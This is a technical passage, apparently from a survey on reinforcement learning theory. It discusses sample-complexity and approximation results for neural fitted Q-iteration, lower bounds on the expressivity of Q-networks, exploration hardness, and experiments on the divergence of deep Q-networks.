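### The regression rate for a smooth function

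In this section, x is the state and s measures smoothness. A function f is Hölder smooth of order s ≤ 1 if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ H‖x − y‖^s for some constant H and all states x and y. For s > 1, the derivatives of f up to order k must exist and be bounded, where k is the largest integer strictly below s, and those of order k must satisfy the same inequality with exponent s − k. Order 2 roughly means bounded second derivatives. Besov spaces extend this idea by measuring smoothness on average over the domain, so a function may be rough in a few places.

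To see how quickly regression can learn such a function, divide the unit cube into cells of side h and fit a polynomial in each. By Taylor's theorem the polynomials can come within order h^s of the function, which gives a squared error of order h^(2s). There are h^(−d) cells, and the noise adds a squared error of order h^(−d)/n. The two balance at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), where the root-mean-square error is of order

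n^(−s/(2s+d)).

Reaching an error of ε thus requires about ε^(−(2+d/s)) samples, and no method has a better exponent for the whole Hölder class. For s = 2 and d = 10, this is ε^(−7). At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is ten million samples and 100,000 cells, even with only about three cells per axis.

The required n also grows as H^(d/s). In the same example, a function with ten times the curvature needs 100,000 times as many samples.

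### What two layers would lose

Along a line, a two-layer ReLU network of width m has at most m + 1 linear pieces. Any function with k linear pieces has a maximum error of at least 1/(8k²) when approximating x² on [0, 1]. The network's maximum error for this target therefore cannot fall faster than m^(−2), even though the target is infinitely differentiable.

Depth removes this limit. Let g be the tent function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Two neurons compute it. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time, and

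x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …

has an error of at most 4^(−(L+1)) after L tent terms. Ten layers with a few neurons each reach an error of 2.4·10⁻⁷, for which a single hidden layer needs more than 700 neurons. Squares give products, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and products give polynomials. A depth that grows like log n is then enough to exploit any order of smoothness.

Two layers also have trouble with functions built in stages, such as the distance-based reward whose Barron norm was exponential in d.

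### Compositional Bellman images

Fan and colleagues founded this line of analysis for neural FQI. They assume that the action set is finite and that, for each action, TQ is a composition of several mappings. Each component of the jth mapping has smoothness β_j and depends on at most t_j inputs. A later mapping with smoothness below 1 magnifies small errors from earlier mappings, so the analysis multiplies β_j by the smoothness of every such later mapping.

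The stage with the largest ratio of t_j to this adjusted smoothness determines the rate. Write d and s for its two values, so that d is now an effective dimension. With n fresh independent samples in every round, the policy loss satisfies

E_μ[Q* − Q^π] ≤ C · φγ/(1 − γ)² · |A| · (log n)^c · n^(−s/(2s+d)) + 4γ^(K+1) R_max/(1 − γ)².

The exponent of n is the regression exponent, because error propagation only multiplies the one-round error by a constant.

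For example, suppose the reward is a cut-off function of the squared distance from a target. The squares and pairwise sums are infinitely differentiable, and the cut-off has a single input. If the cut-off has smoothness 2, the rate for learning this reward is n^(−2/5) in any state dimension. Without this compositional structure, the rate in ten dimensions would be n^(−1/7).

The networks in the theorem have at most a power of log n layers and about n^(d/(2s+d)) non-zero weights, the same as the number of cells in the polynomial argument. They can be wide, but most of their weights are zero and the non-zero ones are far fewer than the samples, so the theorem is not about overparameterised networks. It also assumes exact minimisation, which includes choosing the best set of weights to keep, and ordinary gradient descent does not search over such sets. Fan and colleagues defend the sparsity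 restriction by citing evidence that dense networks contain sparse subnetworks that train to comparable accuracy. *Deep Spectral Q-learning with Application to Mobile Health* (2023) uses the same sparse class, citing Schmidt-Hieber's proof that it attains the optimal rate for smooth functions.

### Reusing one dataset

If every round needs fresh samples and the data come from a fixed log, the K rounds have to split the log, so each gets only part of it. In *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) analyse FQI that reuses the whole dataset in every round. Q_(k−1) then depends on the same transitions as the new targets, so the mean of a target is no longer exactly TQ_(k−1). They point out that an earlier analysis by Le and colleagues overlooked this problem.

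A state that always returns to itself shows the trade-off between reusing and splitting the data. Let each reward have variance σ², with γ = 0.9 and n samples in total. If FQI reuses all n samples in every round, the same noise enters each time, and the estimate converges to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which has variance 100σ²/n. If FQI splits the data into 50 batches, the noise is independent between rounds, but each round has only n/50 samples, and the final variance is about 263σ²/n. Reuse therefore gives the lower variance here, even though its noise is correlated between rounds.

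To handle the correlation in general, the proof bounds the regression error simultaneously for every target TQ that the network class can produce. Those targets must lie in a Besov space of smoothness s. With Q-values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy loss of ε then takes

n = Õ( φ^(1+d/s) · ε^(−2−2d/s) · (1 − γ)^(−4−4d/s) )

samples, where d counts both state and action coordinates. The term d/s in the exponent of ε has doubled compared with independent batches. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues leave open whether this is necessary.

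They argue that reuse still has the advantage at long horizons, such as γ = 0.99 with ε = 0.001. According to the exponents in their table, ignoring φ and logarithms, this is true only if s > 3.5d. In ten dimensions, the Bellman images would need more than 35 derivatives. The self-loop example suggests that the bound understates the benefit of reuse.

The theorem also requires the smoothness s to exceed d/2, or d/p in Besov spaces with integrability exponent p < 2, which excludes s = 2 in ten dimensions. It allows continuous actions, but its concentrability condition compares ν with the distribution of every policy, including deterministic ones. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state, so φ is infinite when ν has a density over the actions. The bound is therefore informative mainly for finite action sets.

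The required networks are small, with about log n layers and a width and number of non-zero weights that grow as n^(2/5), up to logarithmic factors. For a million samples, n^(2/5) is about 250. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier NTK analysis in which the width grows as n^10.

### Dependent replay data

DQN trains on transitions from its own trajectories, and neighbouring transitions resemble each other. Halgryn and colleagues extend the analysis to such data, using a trajectory from a fixed policy in its stationary state. They measure dependence with the τ-mixing coefficient, which is how much knowing the past changes the expected value of a function k steps later, in the worst case over functions with slope at most 1. They assume that this coefficient decays exponentially in k.

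Each regression uses a sample from the replay memory. If the sampler keeps the transitions in time order and never repeats one, two transitions k places apart in the sample are at least k steps apart on the trajectory, so the sample inherits the exponential decay. Contiguous blocks satisfy both conditions, and so does uniform sampling without replacement followed by sorting. The standard DQN sampler does not, because it draws with replacement.

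The networks are fully connected, with no restriction on the number of non-zero weights. The Bellman images are again compositions, and the inputs of each stage may also lie on a set of low Minkowski dimension. A set has Minkowski dimension d if covering it takes about r^(−d) balls of radius r. For instance, pairs of camera frames of a pendulum contain thousands of pixels, but they form a set of dimension two because only the angle and speed vary.

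With d and s taken from the stage with the largest ratio d/s, the policy loss is at most

C · φ/(1 − γ)² · |A|^(1/2) · (log³n / n)^(s/(2s+2d)) + 4γ^(K+1) R_max/(1 − γ)².

The dimension counts twice compared with the rate of Fan and colleagues:

| | Data | Rate | Samples, s = 2, d = 10 | Samples, s = 2, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Independent, fresh each round | n^(−s/(2s+d)) | ε^(−7) | ε^(−3) |
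| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | Independent, reused | n^(−s/(2s+2d)) | Outside the theorem | ε^(−4) |
| Halgryn and colleagues | Dependent | n^(−s/(2s+2d)) | ε^(−12) | ε^(−4) |

At ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, dependence raises the number of samples required from 10 million to 1 trillion in ten dimensions, but only from 1,000 to 10,000 when the effective dimension is two.

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, since nearby transitions contain overlapping information. But in their proof the effective sample size is still of order n/log n, which would slow the rate only by logarithmic factors. The exponent changes because the squared estimation error is about P²/n in their analysis, compared with P/n in the independent case, where P measures the complexity of the network class. In the ten-dimensional example, P is 100,000 in both analyses, so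 a squared error of 0.01 requires about 10⁷ samples in the independent case and 10¹² in theirs.

The extra factor of P comes from the inequality they use to bound averages of dependent data, and they prove no matching lower bound. For trajectories that satisfy the stronger condition of exponential β-mixing, the learner can avoid this factor by keeping only one transition out of every c · log n, for a large enough constant c. The remaining transitions are so nearly independent that the faster rate applies with n/log n in place of n.

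The theorem also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state-action pair, which is rarely true. In the engine example, only the target for keeping a good engine is random, and the other three pairs have no noise. On a trajectory, the next sample also depends on the noise, because the random next state becomes the next input. Fan and colleagues do not need this assumption for independent data. The one-round result covers dependence within a batch, but it treats the previous Q-function as fixed, so it does not cover dependence between a batch and a target network trained on the same replay memory.

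In their experiments, the dependence within replay samples decayed roughly exponentially in all three environments. The trajectories fit the assumption less well in the cart-pole task, where dependence decayed much more slowly. The experiments used a contiguous block sampler, so the results do not directly apply to ordinary DQN.

### Where the smoothness comes from

All three theorems require every network in the class, including those that FQI would never produce, to have a smooth Bellman image. The maximum over actions makes this condition harder to satisfy. If two actions have values x and 1 − x, their maximum is ½ + |x − ½|, which has a kink at ½ although both values are linear.

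Random transitions can smooth the kink away because the current state x enters TQ only through the reward r(x, a) and the density p(x' | x, a) of the next state. This is also why random transitions kept Bellman images in Barron space. If r and p are both Hölder smooth with constant H, then TQ is Hölder smooth with constant at most H(1 + V_max) for every bounded Q, where V_max bounds the Q-values. Low effective dimension can arise in the same way, since every Bellman image depends on only two coordinates of x if r and p do.

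The constant H depends on the amount of noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns the kink above into a curve whose second derivative peaks at about 0.8/σ. An arbitrary bounded Q can oscillate more rapidly, and the second derivative of its image can be of order V_max/σ². In ten dimensions with s = 2, halving σ can multiply H by four and the number of samples required by 4⁵ = 1,024.

Fan and colleagues argue that their assumption can also hold for deterministic transitions x' = h(x, a). A ReLU network is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, and so is a maximum of Lipschitz functions, so TQ is a composition of h with a Lipschitz function. But this Lipschitz function has smoothness 1 and may depend on all d coordinates, so the rate drops to n^(−1/(2+d)) even if h is perfectly smooth. In ten dimensions, reaching error ε then requires on the order of ε^(−12) independent samples.

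The theorem also keeps its constants fixed as n grows, which is a problem here. The slope of the repeated tent function doubles with every layer, so a network with log₂ n layers can have slope n. Under deterministic transitions, each network has a Lipschitz image, but no single constant covers the growing class. An additional bound on the networks' slopes would fix this.

Besov spaces accommodate kinks better, but not well enough to remove the need for noise. A function with a single kink along a line or plane has average smoothness s = 1 + 1/p, where p is the averaging exponent. The requirement s > d/min(p, 2) can then hold only if the state-action dimension d is at most two.

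### Bellman targets of controlled diffusions

Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, works out the smoothing effect for systems that move continuously under random noise. The agent holds an action for a time δ and then chooses again. The noise must act in every direction of the state space. If Q has slope at most L in the state, then TQ has second derivatives in the state that are Hölder continuous with an exponent α below 1. Their size is at most of order

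‖r‖ + δ^(−(1+α)/2) · L,

where ‖r‖ measures the size and smoothness of the reward. The noise accumulated over a time δ has standard deviation proportional to √δ, so shorter steps smooth less. The abstract refers to bounded inputs, but this estimate requires Q to be Lipschitz in the state.

Qi proves only Lipschitz continuity in the action, because the dynamics and reward are assumed only to be Lipschitz in the current action. If the next state were x + a plus Gaussian noise, the expected future value would be as smooth in a as in x. The maximum over the next action does not directly limit the smoothness, since TQ no longer depends on that action once the maximum is taken.

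The smoothness reduces the size of the network needed to approximate the iterates. For error ε, with d state and d_a action coordinates, Qi's architecture needs a width of order

ε^(−d/(2+α)) · δ^(−d(3+α)/(4+2α)) + (εδ)^(−d_a).

For ten state coordinates and α close to 1, the exponent of ε in the first term is about −3.3, compared with −10 for a function that is only Lipschitz. Halving the time step multiplies the first term by about 100.

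These are approximation results for known dynamics, and the analysis uses no samples. Qi states that it does not prove convergence for Q-learning with exploration, replay and stochastic gradients. The noise condition also excludes many mechanical systems, because the noise in them does not act in every direction. For example, a random force on a cart changes its velocity directly, but its position only through the velocity.

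### Learning the transition law first

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, replace the rounds of FQI with a learned model. They train one conditional diffusion model for rewards and another for next states, each on its own batch of independent transitions. A conditional diffusion model generates samples by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, guided here by the state and action. For every state-action pair in a third batch, they generate m rewards and next states, which they use to form an estimated Bellman operator T̂. Finally, they fit a deep ReLU network Q by minimising the average of (T̂Q − Q)².

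Because this step searches for a fixed point directly, the network class only needs to approximate Q*, and the proof does not assume Bellman completeness. This advantage is limited because Chen and colleagues derive the smoothness of Q* from smooth reward and transition densities, which also make every Bellman image smooth. A network class large enough to approximate every function in the Hölder ball is therefore already approximately complete.

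Their ε measures the root-mean-square error in Q*, not the policy loss. With d_x state coordinates, d_a action coordinates and n transitions, the error is at most of order n^(−s/(2d_x+d_a+2s)), up to logarithms. The state dimension counts twice because the transition density is a function of both the current and the next state. They prove a lower bound of order n^(−s/(d_x+d_a+2s)). For ten state coordinates, one action coordinate and s = 2, the upper bound corresponds to ε^(−12.5) samples and the lower bound to ε^(−7.5).

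The assumptions are much stronger than s = 2 suggests. The transition density must be bounded away from zero, so every next state is possible from every state. It must also have bounded derivatives in the current state and action up to order ⌊6s + 3⌋ + 1, which is 16 for s = 2. If the reward is equally smooth, a single FQI regression could use all 16 orders of smoothness and would need only about ε^(−2.7) samples in these eleven dimensions, though possibly with large constants.

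Continuous actions also cause a problem with coverage. The proof uses policies that choose uniformly among all actions within δ of the best value, which avoids comparing ν with a policy concentrated on single actions. The stated rate assumes that the density ratios stay bounded as δ shrinks with n. Suppose there is one action coordinate and the value has a smooth peak at the best action. The near-optimal actions then form an interval of length about √δ, so the density ratio grows at least as fast as δ^(−1/2). If it grows exactly this fast, rebalancing the bound changes the requirement from ε^(−12.5) to about ε^(−15.6).

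The theorem does not cover training. Chen and colleagues assume exact minimisation of the losses and an exact maximum over the continuous actions. To control the discretisation error, they also let the number of denoising steps per generated sample grow faster than any polynomial in n.

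## Where small networks or few samples cannot suffice

Learning Q* with a network requires enough parameters to represent Q*, enough samples to find it, and enough computing time to fit it. Each of these requirements can grow exponentially in the state dimension d or in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and keeping one low does not keep the others low. For instance, a reward function with 51 parameters can take more than 10¹⁸ samples to find.

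### Deep networks of polynomial size

Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, consider a sequence of decision problems, one for each state dimension d, with the same discount factor and the same finite set of actions. The next state is a function t(x, a, ξ) of the state, the action and random noise, and its mean size is bounded over all current states. They make three further assumptions:

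- The reward is at most polynomially large in d, and its slope is at most a constant c that does not depend on d.
- For the same action and noise, two states at distance r lead to next states at most ηr apart, where η < 1/γ.
- Networks with polynomially many parameters in d and 1/ε approximate the reward and t to within ε times a polynomial in d.

Then for every probability distribution μ over states, some ReLU network with at most C · d^C · ε^(−C) parameters is within root-mean-square distance ε of Q* under μ, where C does not depend on d, ε or μ. The condition η < 1/γ limits the slope of Q*. Moving the state by r changes the reward k steps later by at most cη^k r, so the slope is at most the discounted sum c/(1 − γη).

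The proof starts from a method for estimating Q* at a single state by simulation, which Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*. A naive simulation of n rounds of value iteration draws N next states for each action, then does the same from each of those states, and so on, which takes about (N|A|)^n simulations. An error of ε requires N of order 1/ε² and n of order log(1/ε), so the total grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

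Multilevel Picard sampling reduces this cost by writing the last round as a sum of corrections:

TQ_2 = TQ_0 + (TQ_1 − TQ_0) + (TQ_2 − TQ_1).

It estimates the three terms with M³, M² and M samples. Each sample of the last correction takes a lot of computation because Q_2 and Q_1 themselves require simulation. However, Q_2 and Q_1 are close, so a few samples are enough as long as both are evaluated at the same next state.

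Once the random numbers are fixed, the estimate is a function of the starting state, built from copies of t, the reward, maxima and sums. ReLU networks can compute or approximate all of these, so combining them gives a large ReLU network. Its squared error is small on average over the random numbers, so, as with Barron functions, some choice of them gives a network whose squared error is no larger than this average.

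The resulting networks are deep, and the exponent C is very large. Each extra level multiplies the error by some α < 1 and the bound on the number of parameters by about (4|A|M)². α is below 1 only if M exceeds ((1 + γ(2|A| − 1))/(1 − γ))², which is 1,369 for two actions at γ = 0.9. Even with the best choice of M, the parameter bound grows as ε^(−295) in this case and as ε^(−34) at γ = 0.5, not counting the sizes of the reward and transition networks.

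The number of actions must also stay small. A grid with ten values for each of d_a action coordinates has 10^(d_a) actions, so the bound grows exponentially in d_a, like Qi's bound for controlled diffusions.

### A simple system with a complicated Q-function

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2020) construct a problem with a one-dimensional state whose Q-function needs an exponentially wide network. The state s is a number between 0 and 1. Action 0 deletes the first binary digit of s and shifts the others one place to the left. Action 1 does the same, then adds 2^(−H) and drops any whole part, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The reward is the first binary digit of s, minus 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H) if the action is 1.

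For example, let H = 4, so γ = 0.75, and let s = 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the front after three more steps, and its discounted value of γ⁴ = 0.316 exceeds the fee of 0.211, so action 1 is better. If s were 0.10111, action 1 would turn 0.0111 into 0.1000 and lose two of the three future rewards, so action 0 would be better.

In general, the optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. It therefore alternates between actions as s increases and has 2^(H+1) pieces, although the dynamics for each action have at most three linear pieces. The optimal value function is a nowhere differentiable fractal.

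On a one-dimensional input, a ReLU network with L hidden layers of m neurons has at most (m + 1)^L linear pieces. The difference between the two Q-values can change sign at most once per piece, so the greedy policy has at most twice as many pieces. At γ = 0.99, where H = 100, an exact optimal policy therefore requires at least these widths:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3·10³⁰ |
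| 3 | 1.1·10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1,023 |

Dong, Luo and Ma prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the optimal return, even if it is not optimal, has at least on the order of exp(c'H)/H pieces, for some constant c' > 0. A policy with fewer pieces takes the same action throughout most intervals of length 2^(−H), and this action is wrong for half the states in each interval. The policy cannot avoid those states, because shifting digits keeps the distribution of states nearly uniform.

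To see whether such complexity is unusual, they generated 1,000 random problems with a horizon of 10 and piecewise linear dynamics with at most four pieces. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of these problems. When they made the dynamics fluctuate more, it had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of problems. However, in the simulated robotics tasks they examined, they found none where a sufficiently large network failed to represent a good Q-function.

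Planning can reduce the size of the network. If the agent knows the dynamics and looks k steps ahead before using its Q-function, a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough. But planning adds computation, because a simple planner has to compare 2^k action sequences, and the product of pieces and sequences is still 2^(H+1). With H = 10 and k = 5, the agent needs 64 pieces and compares 32 sequences.

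### Why the two results are compatible

Jentzen and colleagues fix γ and let d and 1/ε grow, while Dong, Luo and Ma fix d at 1 and let the horizon 1/(1 − γ) grow. In the Jentzen theorem, C depends on γ, so the bound can be polynomial in d and still be exponential in the horizon.

For fixed γ, the fractal Q-function itself can be approximated to error ε by a function whose number of pieces is polynomial in 1/ε. Ignoring all digits after the nth changes the Q-function by at most 2γ^(n−1) and leaves about 2^n pieces. The number of pieces in this approximation therefore grows as ε^(−6.6) at γ = 0.9 and as ε^(−69) at γ = 0.99.

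The construction also violates the assumptions of Jentzen and colleagues. They require η < 1/γ, but doubling the state gives η = 2, so the condition holds only for γ < ½, and the construction needs γ > ⅔. The reward also jumps from 0 to 1 at s = ½. A second version, with five actions, has continuous dynamics, but their slope is still 2.

A deeper network, with about H layers, can represent the Q-function without exponential width by applying the shift repeatedly. Dong, Luo and Ma tried such an architecture and found it hard to optimise even on a toy problem.

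### Exact Q-values can still be too few

Suppose an oracle gives the learner the exact value of Q* for both actions at every state it visits. The learner fits an infinitely wide two-layer network, which can represent Q*, to these values and, among all exact fits, selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Dong, Luo and Ma prove that this learner still needs a number of samples exponential in H to earn more than 99% of the optimal return.

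Infinite width does not help, because the selection rule returns a fit whose number of neurons grows at most linearly with the number of samples n. If too many neurons bend between two neighbouring data points, merging two of them lowers the sum of the weights without changing the output at the data. At most 32n + 1 neurons therefore remain, so the greedy policy has at most 64n + 4 pieces.

FQI has less information than this learner, since its targets are noisy and depend on the previous fit. But the theorem covers only this rule for selecting the fit. A learner restricted to policies that depend on a single binary digit could identify the digit from a few samples.

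### Searching for one active neuron

When the learner has to choose its own actions, even a single neuron can be exponentially hard to learn. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) studies a problem with one state and one step. The actions are vectors in d dimensions, and the reward is the noiseless output of a ReLU neuron with an unknown weight vector and bias.

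In one example, the actions are vectors of length 1 and the reward is max(θ · a − 0.9, 0) for an unknown unit vector θ. Only actions within about 26° of θ have a positive reward. They make up one in 12,500 actions in ten dimensions and one in 7.5·10¹⁸ in fifty.

Every action outside this region returns 0, which tells the learner only that θ is not close to that action. If θ is random, the probability of finding a positive reward with n actions is at most n times the region's share of the sphere. So any strategy needs at least 6,250 actions for an even chance of finding one in ten dimensions, and at least 3.7·10¹⁸ in fifty. Once the learner finds a positive reward, it can determine θ and the bias exactly from d + 1 nearby actions.

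Dong, Yang and Ma state a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−2)) samples for a policy loss of ε. The exponent depends on how steep the neuron can be. With unit weight vectors, searching a fine enough grid of actions finds the peak in about ε^(−(d−1)/2) tries. In high dimensions, an exponent of d − 2 therefore requires weights that grow as ε shrinks.

In the analysis of FQI, this difficulty appears in the concentrability coefficient. In ten dimensions, if ν is uniform over the actions, a policy that always earns a reward puts all its probability on 1/12,500 of the actions, so φ is at least 12,500.

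### Eluder dimension and optimism

Optimistic exploration algorithms, which pursue the highest reward still consistent with the data, often have regret bounds that depend on the eluder dimension of the function class. The eluder dimension at scale ε is essentially the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some function in the class differs from the true function by more than ε there, even though its squared differences from the true function at all earlier inputs add up to at most ε². It measures how many times a learner can fit all earlier data well and still be wrong by more than ε at the next input.

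For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most R on the unit ball, the eluder dimension is of order d log(R/ε). Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that for a single ReLU neuron with a bias it is at least

(R/(4ε))^(d/2).

With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 10, this is about 9.8 million, compared with about 46 for d log(R/ε). The proof uses many well-separated points on the sphere, each with a neuron that is positive there and zero at all the others. If the true function is zero, observing it at some of these points does not rule out a neuron that is positive at a new one. Dong, Yang and Ma independently proved an exponential lower bound.

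A large eluder dimension does not always make a problem hard. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the earlier example, the eluder dimension stays the same because the differences between functions keep their size. But in ten dimensions, a random action now earns the maximum reward of 0 with probability 99.99%. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also notes that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic for a one-neuron class, where a different algorithm does better.

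Optimistic exploration can fail even when the true reward is linear. Dong, Yang and Ma study this case with a learner that considers every two-layer network of width d. The optimistic algorithm needs exponentially many samples because some network that fits the data always has a high peak in an unexplored direction. A learner restricted to linear functions would need only about d noiseless samples. A larger class can represent more reward functions, but it also leaves the learner more alternatives to rule out.

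Replacing the ReLU with a strictly increasing function with bounded derivatives makes every action carry information about θ, and polynomially many samples are then enough. Polynomially many samples are also enough for two-layer networks with a convex, increasing activation and only negative output weights. The reward is then concave in the action, so every local maximum is global.

For other two-layer networks, Dong, Yang and Ma aim only for a local maximum. Their algorithm learns a model of the reward, its gradient and its curvature, and repeatedly takes the action the model predicts to be best. Its total shortfall from an approximate local maximum over T steps is of order ε^(−2)T^(3/4), which does not depend on the dimension of the action space. In the single-neuron example, however, the flat region with zero reward counts as a local maximum, so the algorithm can meet this guarantee without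 finding the peak.

### Polynomial samples with a simulator

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear RL*, prove polynomial bounds for two-layer ReLU networks when the learner has a simulator. Their class consists of the functions

f(x) = Σ v_j · max(w_j · x, 0), summed over j = 1, …, k,

where x is a known feature vector of the state and action, each v_j is 1 or −1, and k is at most d. The weight vectors w_j must be linearly independent with a bounded condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. The feature vectors must fill a ball around the origin.

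The algorithm works backwards from the last of H steps. At each step it draws feature vectors from a Gaussian distribution, gets state-action pairs with those features from the simulator, and estimates their values. It then recovers the network's weights, starting with a rough estimate from the method of moments, which matches averages computed from the data. The squared loss is strongly convex near the true weights, so gradient descent from this estimate converges to the solution.

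| Transitions | Further assumption beyond realizability | Samples per step, up to polynomial factors in k, κ and H | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | None | d · poly(λ) | Optimal policy |
| Random | Completeness | d/ε² | Policy loss at most ε |
| Random | Gap of ρ between the best action and the rest | d/ρ² | Optimal policy |

In the first row, λ is the product of the singular values after dividing each by the smallest, and it can be exponential in k. For example, if k = 20 and half the singular values are twice the smallest, λ is 1,024 even though κ is only 2. The completeness assumption is either Bellman completeness or policy completeness, which requires the Q-function of every policy to be in the class. With a gap, completeness is not needed, because an error below ρ/4 is enough to identify the optimal action at every later step. The learner can then follow the optimal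 policy in the simulator to obtain unbiased samples of Q*.

The version for Bellman-complete classes runs FQI over a finite horizon and uses weight recovery as the regression step. It does not need a concentrability coefficient because accurate weights make the error small at every state-action pair.

The neurons here have no bias, which explains much of the difference from the single-neuron example. A neuron without a bias is active on half of all directions, so its weights can be learned quickly from random inputs. A constant feature would act as a bias, but then the features could not fill a ball. The lack of a bias also makes completeness hard to satisfy, because the rewards and expected future values must together grow in proportion to the length of the feature vector.

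The networks in this result are narrow, with at most as many neurons as features. Huang and colleagues note that polynomial and neural tangent kernel methods would need about d^(poly(1/ε)) features or samples to approximate the same functions.

Access to a simulator can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In one family of deterministic problems, Q* is a polynomial of degree p in the features. The actions available in a good state have varied features that identify the polynomial quickly, while those in a bad state have features confined to a small set. Every action leads to the bad state, so an online learner never sees the good state after the first step and needs at least on the order of d^p episodes. A learner with a simulator can start in the good state at any step and needs only on the order of dH samples. For d = 10 and p = 5, this is 100,000 episodes compared with about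 10 samples per step, ignoring constants.

### What width buys in computation

Finding the best network of fixed small width is NP-hard even for two neurons, as Pilanci and Ergen noted. Fitting the data exactly is easy if the network has as many neurons as there are data points. For a random direction u, distinct inputs x_i have distinct projections t_i = u · x_i with probability 1. With the inputs sorted by t_i, the i-th neuron is max(u · x − b_i, 0), where b_i is just below t_i. The first data point then determines the first output weight, the second determines the second, and so on.

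For three points with t = 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1, 0 and 1, this gives

f = 2 max(t − 0.5, 0) − 6 max(t − 1.5, 0) + 10 max(t − 2.5, 0).

The function f fits the data exactly, but it equals 7 at t = 4 even though every target is 0 or 1. It also varies only along u. Minimising the path norm as well would select a better fit, but the exact convex program for this has exponentially many patterns when the data have full rank.

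Gradient descent on very wide networks selects the minimum-norm kernel fit, which takes polynomial time to compute, but this limits the learner to functions that the kernel can represent with a moderate norm. For a general two-layer network, the number of samples needed can then grow as d^(poly(1/ε)), the rate Huang and colleagues describe for running time. Their algorithm avoids this growth in both time and samples because it relies on Gaussian inputs and linearly independent neurons. The hardness results concern the worst case over all datasets, and an FQI learner with a fixed batch cannot choose its inputs.

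Exploration can be computationally hard even without a neural network. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) considers linear functions of known features when the Bellman operator T maps every such function to another one. Learning is statistically efficient in this setting if the data are sufficiently exploratory. If the agent has to collect the data itself, computationally efficient algorithms appear to need more samples than are enough in principle. The two main approaches to exploration that work in simpler settings both fail here.

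Computing the value of a single state is a much easier task if a simulator is available. Beck and colleagues' method does this in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, for a fixed discount factor and a finite set of actions, without fitting a network. But an agent that used it to act would have to run a new simulation at every state it visits, whereas FQI runs its regressions once and then only evaluates the fitted function.

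Randomisation can also help to compute the whole value function. According to Rawat, Rust showed in 1997 that a random Bellman operator breaks the curse of dimensionality for problems with discrete choices, because random sampling breaks it for integrals over many variables. Bray (2022) found that this result applies only to a narrow class of problems, in which all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables behave almost like independent uniform random numbers. The agent can therefore predict or control very little of a high-dimensional state.

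## What experiments show about wide Q-networks

The theorems guarantee that FQI works under certain conditions, mainly approximation of the Bellman images, coverage by the data, independent samples and exact fitting. Q-learning may also work when these conditions fail, and experiments can show how much each one matters in practice.

### How often Q-networks diverge

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. The triad is function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping (building targets from the current estimates). They ran each of 336 settings three times per game. The networks had two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 64 to 512 neurons. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 100 in absolute value.

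The estimates did not grow without limit in any run. Van Hasselt and colleagues call estimates above 100 soft divergence. This occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, which computes its targets from the network it is training. Many estimates climbed past a million and then fell back below 100. Double Q-learning was much more stable. It picks the next action with the main network and evaluates it with a frozen copy, which reduces the upward bias from taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

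| Change in the setting | Soft divergence, Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step targets | 94% → 21% | Falls |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | About 10% at every size |

Ten-step targets sum ten observed rewards before adding an estimate, so the estimate has weight 0.90 instead of 0.99. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large errors more often. Its effect is relevant to the coverage assumption because the sampling distribution also determined whether the two-state example diverged.

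The effect of network size was not what van Hasselt and colleagues expected, but it fits the kernel analysis, in which extra parameters stabilised learning only when the targets were frozen. Larger networks still achieved higher scores. Some Q-learning runs played well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

Adding a parameter to the two-state example reproduces the rise and fall of the estimates. The state values w and 2w become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and training adjusts both w and u, starting from u = 0. At γ = 0.9 with equal sampling, w grows at first and pushes u up. Once u exceeds about 2.35, w starts to shrink, and both state values go to 0. If we linearise this model around w = 1 and u = 0, as the kernel analysis does for wide networks, the features stay fixed and the values spiral outwards, so in this example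 the change in features prevents divergence.

### Separating the sources of error

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* used eight problems small enough to compute Q* exactly, including grid worlds, a discretised pendulum and a random graph with 256 states. The networks had two hidden layers, one more than those in Gaur and colleagues' theorem. A run counted as divergent if its largest Q-value exceeded ten times that of Q*, and only 0.9% of the runs with function approximation diverged.

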